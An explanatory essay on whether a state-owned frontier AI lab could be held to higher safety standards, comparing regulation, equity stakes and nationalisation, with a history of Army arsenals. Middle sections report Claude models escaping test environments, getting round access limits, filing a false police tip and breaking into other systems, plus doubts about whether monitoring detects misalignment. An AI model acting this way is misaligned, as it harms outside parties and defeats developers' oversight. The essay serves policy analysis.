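# Could a state-owned frontier AI lab be built and held to higher safety standards?

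## What state ownership means, and what "higher standards" would be higher than

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. In late 2026 the leading companies, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google, are all privately owned. A state-owned frontier lab would train such models, and a government would own its assets, including the models. Some writers and politicians want one, partly because they expect it to be safer than a company that has to consider investors and rivals.

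That expectation depends on two vague terms. "State-owned" can cover anything from a minority shareholding to a government department staffed by civil servants. "Higher safety standards" can mean stricter written rules, stricter inspection or fewer accidents, and an organisation can easily have one without the others.

### What a frontier lab does, and where the safety decisions fall

Researchers at a frontier lab first try out new training data, designs and practice tasks on small models. The lab then commits to a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights. These are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Staff test the result, and the company releases it, usually by letting customers send requests to a copy on computers it controls, but sometimes by publishing the weights for anyone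 to download.

Developers make safety decisions throughout this process. Before a training run, they decide how large it should be and how to protect the weights from theft. During testing, they decide which dangerous abilities to look for and which results should alarm them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a fairly typical set of checks: pre-release tests for specific risks, tests for "reward hacking" (scoring well by cheating at the task), and an assessment of misalignment (a model's tendency to act on aims its developers did not intend).

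At release, the company decides who gets the model and with what safeguards. Anthropic released Opus 4 with tighter security and weapons-related safeguards before it had worked out whether the model was dangerous enough to need them. It went further with Mythos, a 2026 model unusually good at finding software flaws. It kept Mythos from the general public and gave it to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*.

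Outsiders tend to overlook the decision to use a model internally. Labs put new models to work on their own code and experiments, sometimes well before any customer sees them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the review that comes before internal deployment. A rule that applied only at release would miss this work, and some of the most awkward incidents of 2026 happened during testing and internal use.

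### Forms of state involvement

The forms below run roughly from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Form | Who owns the weights | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | The company | The company, within legal limits |
| Soft nationalisation: growing government control with no change of owner | The company | The company on paper, with officials holding more and more influence |
| Equity stake | The company, with the government as a shareholder | Management, under a board that the government may help elect |
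| Public option: a government-run service that competes with private ones | The government, for its own model only | A public body, for its own model only |
| Contractor-operated lab | The government | The government agency that holds the contract |
| Government-operated lab | The government | Officials |
| Takeover of existing firms | The government, after it acquires the firms or their labs | Whoever the government puts in charge |

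Ownership matters less to the right-hand column than the table's ordering suggests, because the US government has already restricted access to a model it did not own. In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order with a voluntary 30-day procedure through which labs can show new models to the government before release. The Cairo Review explains that the order created neither a licence nor a veto. The government nonetheless directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, because it believed that someone had found a way round the model's safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. Nobody could point to a settled rule about who had the last word, but officials still held back a product that its maker considered ready.

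The Cairo Review concludes that the fight has shifted from ownership to authority. That seems right for release decisions, but an owner also controls earlier decisions about what the lab trains, how fast it moves, how much computing goes to safety research, and whether to start a training run when a rival has just pulled ahead. A regulator can forbid some of those choices, but it is much harder for it to make a reluctant company spend generously on safety research.

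The US government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel, and in June 2026 President Trump expressed interest in public stakes in the leading AI labs. A minority stake gives the government votes and dividends, but not the right to station inspectors at the company. The government also profits when the company grows quickly, which can conflict with its job of regulating the company.

The public option doesn't quite fit in the table, because the term describes a lab's relation to the market but not who runs it. Civil servants could run one, or a university could do so under contract. Either way, the private labs would carry on as before, so a public option could be very cautious without reducing the risks from their models.

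Both the contractor-operated and government-operated forms have long histories in weapons work. The government owns Los Alamos and Livermore, which design American nuclear weapons, but contractors run them. The US Army staffed its arsenals, which designed and made weapons and ammunition, with government employees. The choice between the two forms determines who hires the staff and how much they are paid. Using a contractor also adds a layer between the people doing the work and the officials who answer for it.

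Only a takeover would remove the private competitors. The Cairo Review considers a takeover the least likely course for the United States, barring a crisis, because it would raise questions of compensation, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional law that no one could resolve quickly. But a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence, which the article treats as an early sign of contingency planning. The article expects the government to escalate in stages: mandatory reporting, then required permission for some training runs and deployments, then classified work inside the labs, with seizure as the last resort.

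### Three meanings of "higher safety standards"

A written standard is what the rules require, an enforced standard is what someone can make the operator do, and a safety record is what has happened.

Public ownership does not by itself ensure that safety standards are enforced. NASA, a government agency, had a written standard in the mid-1980s but little to enforce it. The presidential commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which killed seven people, found that NASA had placed a formal constraint on launches because of damage to the seals in the booster rockets, and that managers then waived it flight after flight. No outside safety regulator had the power to ground the shuttle.

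A good safety record can also mislead. Years without a disaster may reflect careful work, or they may only mean that the technology was not yet powerful enough to do much damage, and this uncertainty applies to AI in 2026.

### What private labs answer to in late 2026

Much of what constrains a frontier lab is still its own safety framework, the rules it publishes on which dangerous capabilities trigger which precautions. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties stronger controls to thresholds in hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself. This is self-regulation, in which the body that runs a hazardous activity also writes and enforces the safety rules.

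The trouble with self-regulation is that companies can revise their own rules. Anthropic's report lists its changes since the previous edition, including updated thresholds for two of the dangers it covers, automated AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons. Earlier in 2026, the company had dropped a bigger commitment, a promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks.

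*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts the argument that followed. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, included the dropped commitment in a list of nine complaints. Another complaint was that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with nothing binding about internal deployments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility and listed things the company had done for safety at real commercial cost, such as aggressively filtering dangerous biology requests and delaying Mythos. Both lists may well be accurate, but the old commitment lasted only as long as Anthropic wanted it to, and no outsider could have held the company to it.

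American states have started to write some of this into law. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the beginnings of a harmonised approach. The three laws are similar, but as of early December 2026 only California's is in force. Since January it has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The Illinois law also starts in 2027, and from 2028 it will require a yearly independent audit. The law firm Morrison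 Foerster identifies this as the first such requirement in any state in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

These laws mostly require companies to disclose information. A million dollars is negligible to a firm that spends billions on computing. Three proposals before Congress include the power to block a dangerous model, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), but none has passed.

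The European Union has gone further. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (The Next Web, August 2026) reports that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the European market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That makes the Commission a full external regulator, a separate body with legal power to inspect and penalise. It has barely begun to use that power. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over AI agents that had escaped test environments and broken into other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, even the strongest regulator in the field has power mainly over the sale of models and little over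 what happens inside the lab.

### Two tests of the system

In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of the part of Anthropic's August report that rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that this rating had risen from "very low" in the previous report. It also notes that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous requests, and had not noticed the gap at the time.

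In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. The good record up to July 2026 is therefore little evidence of how well the same precautions would work with a more capable model.

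The terms of the review matter too. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In November METR published two further reports based on much deeper access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated AI research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. So although the evaluators saw more than before, the public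 could check less of what they saw. A state lab would not have this commercial motive for withholding evidence, but it could classify the evidence instead.

The other test came on 9 October 2026, when Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web access. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and briefed the White House.

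One case shows how slowly such incidents can come to light. On 18 July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It submitted a form on a Philadelphia police site suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site's records listed the tip as spam, and it never reached the police, who learned of it from Anthropic nearly twelve weeks later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). California's 15-day deadline almost certainly did not apply, because SB 53 reserves "critical safety incident" for more serious matters, such as deaths, injuries, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe.

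Anthropic did publish all this, and it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. There is also some evidence that outside scrutiny helps even when it is voluntary. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of them, which dated from January. Staff found it in August, after they had started gathering transcripts to share with METR.

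### What to ask of a state programme

A state lab would meet this standard if it could not rewrite its own thresholds, if an outsider could halt its training runs and its internal use of models, or if it had fewer accidents and they became known sooner. State ownership guarantees none of these. The best evidence on whether it helps comes from hazardous programmes that governments have already run, and three questions help to sort that evidence.

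Did the state body stay at the technical frontier? Amodei argues that a company's good example influences its competitors far more when the company is at the frontier. The same applies to a public lab, because one that trains last year's models could be perfectly safe and have no effect on the dangerous ones. Who set the state body's safety rules, and could anyone outside it stop the work? What does its record show, including anything kept secret at the time?

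## The proposals for a public lab and the arguments over them

Most people who want a publicly owned AI lab mainly want governments to depend less on a few companies, the public to share the profits, or universities to have models as good as a bank's. They usually treat safety as an extra benefit. But a lab built for one of these purposes can be badly designed for another. For example, a model that anyone can inspect and run is hard to secure.

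### What the proposals would build

Sitaraman, a law professor, and Pascal, a former White House official, made the fullest American case for a public option in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024). They wanted the federal government to build its own data centres, train its own models on them and hire its own people to do the work. Private labs would continue to operate, under rules borrowed from railways and telephone companies. Cloud providers, for instance, would have to serve all customers on equal terms. They considered existing federal schemes too small and too reliant on industry. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot that gives academics computing time, depended on AI companies to contribute much of it.

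The columnist Ezra Klein called for a publicly controlled frontier model in the New York Times in May 2026. New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026), a blog post containing Claude's summary of his essay, lists the rest of the agenda: subsidised computing for universities and public agencies, guaranteed government purchases of AI solutions to public problems, help for citizens dealing with government services, and new public datasets. Klein complained that people talk about preventing harm and forget to ask what AI could do for them. His argument supports public ownership of a model but does not show that a public owner would be careful.

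Security technologist Bruce Schneier has also argued for a public option. *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, on his blog Schneier on Security, describes federally funded models that set a baseline of price, quality and ethical practice for companies to match or beat. *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026), on the same blog, argues for a Canadian version on the grounds that relying on American firms for essential services is dangerous.

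In August 2026 Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders went further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders 2026). They pointed out that frontier models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and compete with free models that are only slightly worse. They want the government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors give up on them, and to split the companies' work in two. A publicly managed body, similar to a national laboratory, would develop the models under congressional oversight. Local or regional utilities would run the models for users, much as they supply water and electricity, at strictly regulated prices.

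As a safety plan, this has two weaknesses. First, anyone who runs a model needs its weights, so a network of local operators would give thieves more places to copy them from. Second, the government would step in when investors decided that the labs were worth little, which is unrelated to danger. If cheaper rivals had caused the collapse, they would still have comparable models. The collapse also did not look imminent in late 2026. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, October 2026) put the two companies' combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July, although revenue is not profit.

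Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the security firm Gladstone AI started with the problem of espionage. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), they spent a year studying how a national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more capable than humans at all tasks, might work. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators, and concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. They thought that if one department had to oversee the project, it would probably be the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers and nuclear security.

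But most of the energy, defence and national security specialists consulted for the report, some of them inside government, did not think the government would run such a project well from day to day. The report, the most detailed investigation of a national AI project, therefore favours a partnership over a lab staffed by civil servants. The existing labs would do the building, and their investors would earn a return on models that the project could safely sell. The government would supervise the project and pay for the security, oversight and AI control research that investors have little reason to fund.

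### Shares in the companies

The proposals for public shareholdings have attracted the most political interest. By early June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government take 50% of the stock of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* explains that a public fund would hold the shares and distribute the returns to the public. The government would also get voting rights and equal representation on each board, and Sanders wants it to use these powers to block harmful decisions.

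Some in the industry support smaller stakes. Daily Maverick's *The surprising new socialist inclinations of big tech* (2026) describes a panel of investors who rejected 50% but suggested 5–10% as a condition of doing business in the United States. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested 5%, according to a Financial Times report cited in Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*.

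Schneier and Nathan Sanders share the senator's aims and do not reject public shareholdings outright, but they think taxes and a public option would work better. Their main example of the risks of shareholdings is Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. In their Schneier on Security essay, they argue that this ownership did not make the companies greener and that Norway's dependence on them held back its climate policy. They expect a government that owned half of the AI industry to favour deregulation and rapid adoption for the same reason.

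Half the votes would still give officials far more control than a 5% holding, and even a special share can let them overrule managers. Adam Thierer, writing in June 2026 for R Street, a free-market think tank, describes how the Trump administration used its "golden share" in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. But nothing in that arrangement would make officials use the same power over an AI company to delay a risky training run.

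### The safety argument, premise by premise

Sitaraman and Pascal give safety only a page or two, but they make the clearest argument that public ownership itself would help. They argue that companies spend too little on AI safety research because its benefits go to everyone, so the government should do its own, and needs its own frontier models to do so. They also make the stronger claim that if an AI with catastrophic abilities does appear, they would rather have public employees, who answer to elected politicians, deal with it first than corporate engineers.

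The stronger claim, that officials would encounter a dangerous model before anyone else, holds only if the public lab overtakes every private lab, since private labs would keep operating under the proposal. A public lab that was a year behind could still do useful safety research, but on models whose dangers others had already encountered.

Sitaraman and Pascal's first premise is that the government would probably handle such a model in a closed, classified facility, which could help contain it. The incidents of 2026 lend this some support, since a Claude model could not have sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police from a computer with no internet connection. However, Anthropic later cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations without a change of ownership.

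A properly closed facility is also difficult to build. Harris and Harris toured an AI data centre with former special forces operators, who identified an attack costing $20,000–30,000 that could put a $2 billion site out of action for at least six months. Cheap additions would have blocked the simplest versions of the attack, but other problems are harder to fix. Some components have only Chinese suppliers, and several teams had studied whether existing data centres could be upgraded to resist a hostile state and provisionally concluded that they could not. A government lab would need a new building and would buy its parts from many of the same factories.

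A national project might not stay closed, either. Harris and Harris mention that it might loosen its containment so that its AI could support hacking operations against other countries. A security agency would have reasons that a company does not have for connecting a powerful model to the outside world.

The second premise is that companies want to release products early and officials do not. Anthropic's retreat in 2026 from its promise to pause unilaterally fits this premise, but its decision to withhold Mythos from the public does not. Many of the lab insiders Harris and Harris interviewed doubted that their leaders would act on signs that a model was deceiving people, especially under pressure to release new abilities.

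Without a profit motive, a lab would still have other reasons to hurry. The same report warns that competition with China would press a national project to put its systems to use quickly, perhaps before anyone knew how to control them. Early release is also only part of the danger. The Claude incidents happened in testing and internal use, where no sale was at stake, and a state lab would also test its models and use them internally.

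The last premise is that government has decades of experience in guarding extremely dangerous things and is "generally quite good at" it. Sitaraman and Pascal give nuclear and cyber weapons, disease samples and state secrets as examples, but cite nothing for this judgement. Of these, cyber weapons are the most like model weights, because a thief who copies the file has the weapon. Government has had a serious failure in guarding them. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had apparently come from the US National Security Agency, and criminals and foreign states soon used them.

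But the premise requires only that the government do better than the companies, and Harris and Harris's research suggests that this wouldn't be hard. In their earlier research, which ended in early 2024, lab insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher repeated a joke that the lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of all the spying. Most labs had improved somewhat by 2025, but not enough, according to the report. A government would quite plausibly protect weights better. That would still leave the other half of the problem, which is that AI agents have now broken out of test environments on their own.

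### Rules for a careful project

None of these premises explains how anyone would make a state lab stop. The most specific answer comes from Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every area of thought. The paper imagines that the US government has brought all such work into one project under its control, and it takes no side on whether that would be wise. Hastings-Woodhouse drew on semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer has prepared topics but can follow up freely, with experts in AI safety and governance. The paper does not state how many there were. It proposes seven features:

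1. Technical staff report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing, and whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list. Those who raise concerns get legal protection.
2. Any member of the technical staff who suspects imminent danger can halt a training run immediately. Keeping it halted requires approval from increasingly senior people. The president can also order a halt.
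3. A civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, approves or refuses large training runs and the internal use of new models.
4. Auditors check that the project follows its own safety rules, while a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage.
5. An intelligence office tracks rival countries' progress and plans for crises such as stolen weights or threats of attack.
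6. A national laboratory develops ways to check whether countries are keeping to an agreement to limit AI.
7. The project sets limits, with the board's approval, on how much authority AI systems have over its research and how far they may speed it up.

The board is the most important part of the proposal. The technical team would have to present a safety case to it before the main training run, after it, before internal use, and before the model gets access to new systems or data. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptably low, and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it each time. Private labs still mostly decide on internal use for themselves.

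Congress could impose much of this on private companies as well. But a single project could set one threshold for pausing without the risk that a less careful American competitor would overtake it, an advantage that would be hard to achieve through regulation. A public option would not have that advantage, because those competitors would remain.

Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a project that followed the rules strictly would probably have to stop and wait for the science to advance, because nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. The paper also warns that a project without enough caution and security might do more damage to national security than leaving AI development as it is. If the government merged the labs and then skipped the safeguards, it would have removed competition without making development more cautious. The proposed features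 draw on examples such as nuclear regulation, aviation and Toyota's assembly lines, and no one has tried all of them together at an AI lab.

### The case against

Thierer objects that nobody knows in advance which technical approach will work. Competing firms find out by trying, and some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago. A government that owns labs has to choose which firms and methods to back, and firms then put their effort into pleasing officials. R Street cites OECD studies which found that political interference blurs responsibility in state-owned companies and makes them less efficient. Thierer also fears for free speech if officials can shape models' output.

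Supporters can reply that a public option would leave private labs free to experiment. That answers most of the objection about innovation, but Thierer also borrows an argument from Alfred Kahn, the economist who helped to dismantle America's airline regulator in the 1970s. Kahn observed that an agency responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to equate the public interest with the interests of the existing companies. Thierer uses this against protected monopolies, but it may apply even more strongly to safety, because a department that has staked billions and its reputation on a lab has a strong motive to believe that the lab is safe. Competition from private labs would do little to change that motive.

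Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, replied to Klein that a government AI "would be obsolete before it was finished". *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026) gives the reasons. The tax authority needed billions of dollars to update its systems, partly to replace a nearly extinct programming language. The health insurance site Healthcare.gov failed at launch after years of preparation. Politicians would fight over where to put the data centres and attach conditions about union labour or American parts, and each new administration might change which news sources the model treated as reliable. The government would also have to outbid the world's richest companies for chips and engineers.

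Sitaraman and Pascal also cite the launch of Healthcare.gov, but they blame its problems on decades of contracting out government technology and conclude that the government needs more of its own experts. They also list several successes: the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb; the Apollo moon landings; the internet; and Operation Warp Speed, which sped Covid-19 vaccines into use. These projects show that governments can get ambitious technology built quickly, but they are weaker evidence for a lab run by civil servants, since companies and universities did much of the work and private firms made the Warp Speed vaccines.

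The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood makes a similar objection in notes on *The National Security Case for Public AI*. He argues that the public sector can't build its own "shadow version" of what the AI industry has done collectively, and that the industry grew out of cooperation between companies, universities and government. If he is right, a public lab would struggle to reach the frontier without the companies it was meant to replace or compete with.

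Vikram Khanna of Singapore's Straits Times concedes the most of any critic. In *Who should own AI?*, Khanna (2026) answers two economists, Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, who had argued for nationalising parts of the industry. They compared AI to nuclear power, which states control because it can light cities or destroy them. They also objected to the power of a handful of firms and thought the public deserved a return on the research it had funded. In the DBS podcast *AI and National Interest with Dr. Anthony Annett*, they responded to the objections that public ownership comes too late, isn't feasible and would harm innovation.

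Khanna replies that inspectors can fence off a reactor and track uranium, while AI is code and know-how that has already spread across borders, including through Chinese models that anyone can download. He sees no sense in nationalising the thousands of small firms that build applications, and he regards chips and data centres as a supply problem. But he accepts that the safety argument is strongest for frontier models. He writes that nationalising those labs may produce safer AI but would very likely also produce "slower and less capable AI".

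People worried about catastrophe could see a public lab's slower pace as an advantage. Harris and Harris discussed the risk of losing control of a superintelligence with twelve current or former frontier researchers, whose estimates typically ranged from 10% to 80%. Those numbers are guesses, but anyone who takes even the lowest seriously would accept a delay of some years to reduce the risk. The delay helps only if other developers slow down too, because otherwise one of them would build the dangerous model despite the public lab's caution.

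### Whether a national project would speed up the race

A government lab could also make other countries develop AI faster. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) ranked three ways of developing advanced AI: private companies, a national project, and a partnership between the United States, its allies and the companies. The national project ranked first for security against theft but last for avoiding rivalry, keeping the peace and preventing misuse by whoever controls the AI. Other states might fear that the government would use the technology against them, and might respond by racing, cutting corners on safety or threatening conflict.

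Belfield prefers the allied partnership, ranking it first on everything except security and feasibility. The rankings are one researcher's judgement, and Belfield acknowledges that the field has not reached a consensus. Still, the reasoning about rivals is hard to dismiss, because Beijing could see a commercial lab's progress as business but would find it harder to see a classified government project that way.

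Washington could not hide such a project either. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that its electricity use would give it away. They expected China to accelerate its own work and try to disrupt the American effort. Their plan calls for the United States to run its own operations to delay Chinese AI from the start, which makes Belfield's fear more realistic.

They argue in defence that the race has already begun. China had announced 1 trillion yuan of investment in AI infrastructure in January 2025, which they value at about $275 billion in local purchasing power, and they doubted that it could compete much harder. That may be true of spending, but the argument is less convincing about sabotage and military threats, which could still increase a great deal.

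A country can also rush because it overestimates its opponent's progress. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. The paper therefore proposes keeping the intelligence office separate from the people building the AI, who might exaggerate the threat to justify going faster.

A public lab's effect on the AI race depends on its form. A government takeover of the existing labs would end the race between American companies but could intensify the one with China. A public option would probably alarm China less, but it would add another competitor at home. Government shareholdings would leave the existing labs racing much as before, unless officials used their votes to slow them down.

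Even a well-designed project would face the problem of getting rival states to cooperate once it had stopped. If a danger forced a long pause, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the United States tell China, ideally share verifiable evidence of the danger, and seek a treaty. Harris and Harris reported that no national security professional they had spoken to took cooperation with China or Russia on superintelligence seriously, because trust was so low. A national project would probably draw many of its leaders from that profession.

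## Springfield Armory and Frankford Arsenal: government weapons makers that lost their lead

For most of its history, the US Army designed its own rifles and made many of them in its arsenals. These arsenals are the closest American precedent for a government-operated AI lab. Springfield Armory in Massachusetts was the centre for rifles, and Frankford Arsenal in Philadelphia was the Army's ammunition laboratory. Springfield produced what may have been the best infantry rifle of the Second World War, but twenty years later a small private company came up with a better design. Both sites had closed by 1977.

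The M16, the rifle that overtook them, then jammed in Vietnam, and some soldiers died trying to clear it. Durham (2021) warns in *The M-16* that many popular accounts of the jamming are vague or wrong. The Army's own records give a more complicated account than the simple story that rigid officials ruined a brilliant private invention.

### One customer and one job

Congress authorised national armouries in 1794, and Springfield, which had stored weapons during the Revolutionary War, began to make muskets. At first workers filed the parts of each musket until they fitted together, so a part from one would rarely work in another. The Army's Ordnance Department, which was in charge of weapons, wanted parts that soldiers could swap. Springfield achieved this over the next half-century and became a leader in precision manufacture. It used specialised machine tools, and its inspectors checked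 every part against the same dimensions with metal templates called gauges.

In *Conservative Innovators and Military Small Arms* (1989), a history written for the National Park Service, Raber, Malone and colleagues conclude that the demand for interchangeable guns created a factory system with enormous but very specialised strengths. They think historians have often overstated how much of that system other industries could use. Springfield had one customer and one main job for most of its life, and federal funding, though uneven, continued through many economic crises.

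Raber and colleagues write of "the costs of perfection". Machines and gauges built to make one rifle extremely well are of limited use for the next, so a new model meant expensive retooling. The existing equipment also gave the Army a reason to keep its old designs. Squires, in *The AR-15 … the M-16*, cites the historian Edward Ezell's finding that machinery for making earlier rifles inhibited the thinking of people developing new ones.

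The U.S. Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968) describes an episode that shows this happening decades before the M16. The panel, made up mostly of Army officers, collected more than 3,500 documents. In 1928 an Army board, which soldiers called the Pig Board because it shot pigs to study wounds, recommended a smaller .276-inch cartridge for the next rifle because light, fast bullets were more lethal at normal ranges. Ordnance officers objected that the change would complicate supply and make the tools for .30-inch weapons and ammunition obsolete. In 1932 General Douglas MacArthur, then the Army's Chief of Staff, sided with them.

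John Garand, a government designer at Springfield, adapted his semi-automatic M1 to the old cartridge, and the rifle was still superb. The Army adopted it in 1936. Supporters of a private rival, the Johnson rifle, complained that the Army had rigged a comparison in 1940. The panel concluded that an almost untried design had simply lost to a thoroughly tested one, and that the M1 had put the United States ahead of the other world powers. Springfield had the same single customer and the same conservative Ordnance Department when it made its best rifle as when it fell behind, so neither can fully explain its decline.

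### Twelve years to the M14

Raber and colleagues describe the years from 1941 to 1968 as a failed transition from production to development. The main evidence is the M14, the last Springfield rifle. The Army asked for a lightweight automatic rifle in June 1945, looked at ten designs, tested the leading one against a Belgian rifle for four years, and adopted the M14 in 1957. A Senate subcommittee blamed the slow pace on a shortage of money and "a lack of emphasis".

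The result was only a minor improvement on the M1. It weighed no less, and few soldiers could control it when firing automatically from the shoulder, so the Army withheld the automatic-fire lever from most of them. Much of the trouble came from the powerful 7.62 mm cartridge that the NATO allies had agreed on in 1953. It was about the same calibre as the old .30 and made a truly light rifle almost impossible.

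The Soviet AK-47 had already avoided this problem by using a shorter, weaker cartridge of the same calibre, which made automatic fire easier to control. The AK-47 also came from a state arms industry, so it is hard to blame public ownership alone for the M14.

Production of the M14 also went badly. The Army split the work between Springfield and private firms, deliveries ran late, and some early rifles from one contractor, Harrington & Richardson, had metal bodies made of the wrong steel. In 1961 Robert McNamara, the new Secretary of Defense, told senators that the project's handling was a disgrace. Years later, testers still recorded 4.76 stoppages per 1,000 rounds, which they attributed to poor quality control. Springfield's design was dated, but private companies were responsible for some of the manufacturing failures.

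### A rifle from outside

In 1957 General Willard Wyman, head of the Continental Army Command, asked several gunmakers for a much lighter rival weapon. It had to weigh no more than six pounds loaded, fire automatically, and pierce a steel helmet at 500 yards. Eugene Stoner of Armalite, a small division of the Fairchild aircraft company, responded with the AR-15. It fired a .223-inch (5.56 mm) bullet and used aluminium and plastic to save weight.

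The Army's Infantry Board tested the AR-15 in 1958 and recommended considering it as a replacement for the M14. The AR-15 malfunctioned less often, though it had been in development for less than a year and the M14 for about ten. Both rifles still malfunctioned too often, and the board tested only four of each. A field experiment in California the next year suggested that five to seven men with AR-15s could do the work of ten with M14s.

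A board of generals then liked the idea of a small, fast bullet but wanted a different calibre. In January 1959 General Maxwell Taylor, the Chief of Staff, kept the NATO cartridge. His advisers gave largely the same reasons as in 1932 (cost, factories and existing stocks) and added the NATO agreement. The U.S. Army's panel later found no evidence that anyone had raised the smaller cartridge with the allies.

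The AR-15 survived because the Army wasn't the only possible buyer. In 1960 the Air Force wanted a new rifle for its base guards, and its vice chief, General Curtis LeMay, liked the AR-15. The purchase would have cost less than $2 million a year, a trivial sum for the Air Force, but Defense Department officials blocked it and a congressional committee declined to approve it. In December 1961 LeMay and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff took a related dispute, over which weapon to send to South Vietnam's army, to President Kennedy, who chose old carbines. The Air Force finally got its first 8,500 AR-15s in May 1962. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency had meanwhile sent 1,000 to Vietnam for testing, and its enthusiastic report helped bring the question of the AR-15 to the White House.

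### The disputed tests of 1962 and 1963

In October 1962 McNamara asked the Army to compare the M14, the AR-15 and the AK-47. The Army rated the M14 better for penetration, night firing and reliability, and the AR-15 better for automatic fire and ease of carrying. Both met the other requirements, and the reviewers thought the AR-15's faults were easy to correct.

Before the comparison was over, the Secretary of the Army told the Inspector General to investigate whether it was fair. The Inspector General found that the instructions, firing conditions and recording of data had been impartial. But staff at the Infantry School and the Infantry Board, some of whom were attached to the M14, had analysed and written up the results in ways that tended to favour it. The two higher commands that reported on the tests had noticed this and discounted the doubtful material.

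So this was less serious than rigging the test, and the bias came from the infantry, whose soldiers would carry the rifle, not from Springfield's staff. The Infantry Board had itself recommended the AR-15 in 1958, but by 1962 the M14 was the Army's official rifle and many officers had defended it in public.

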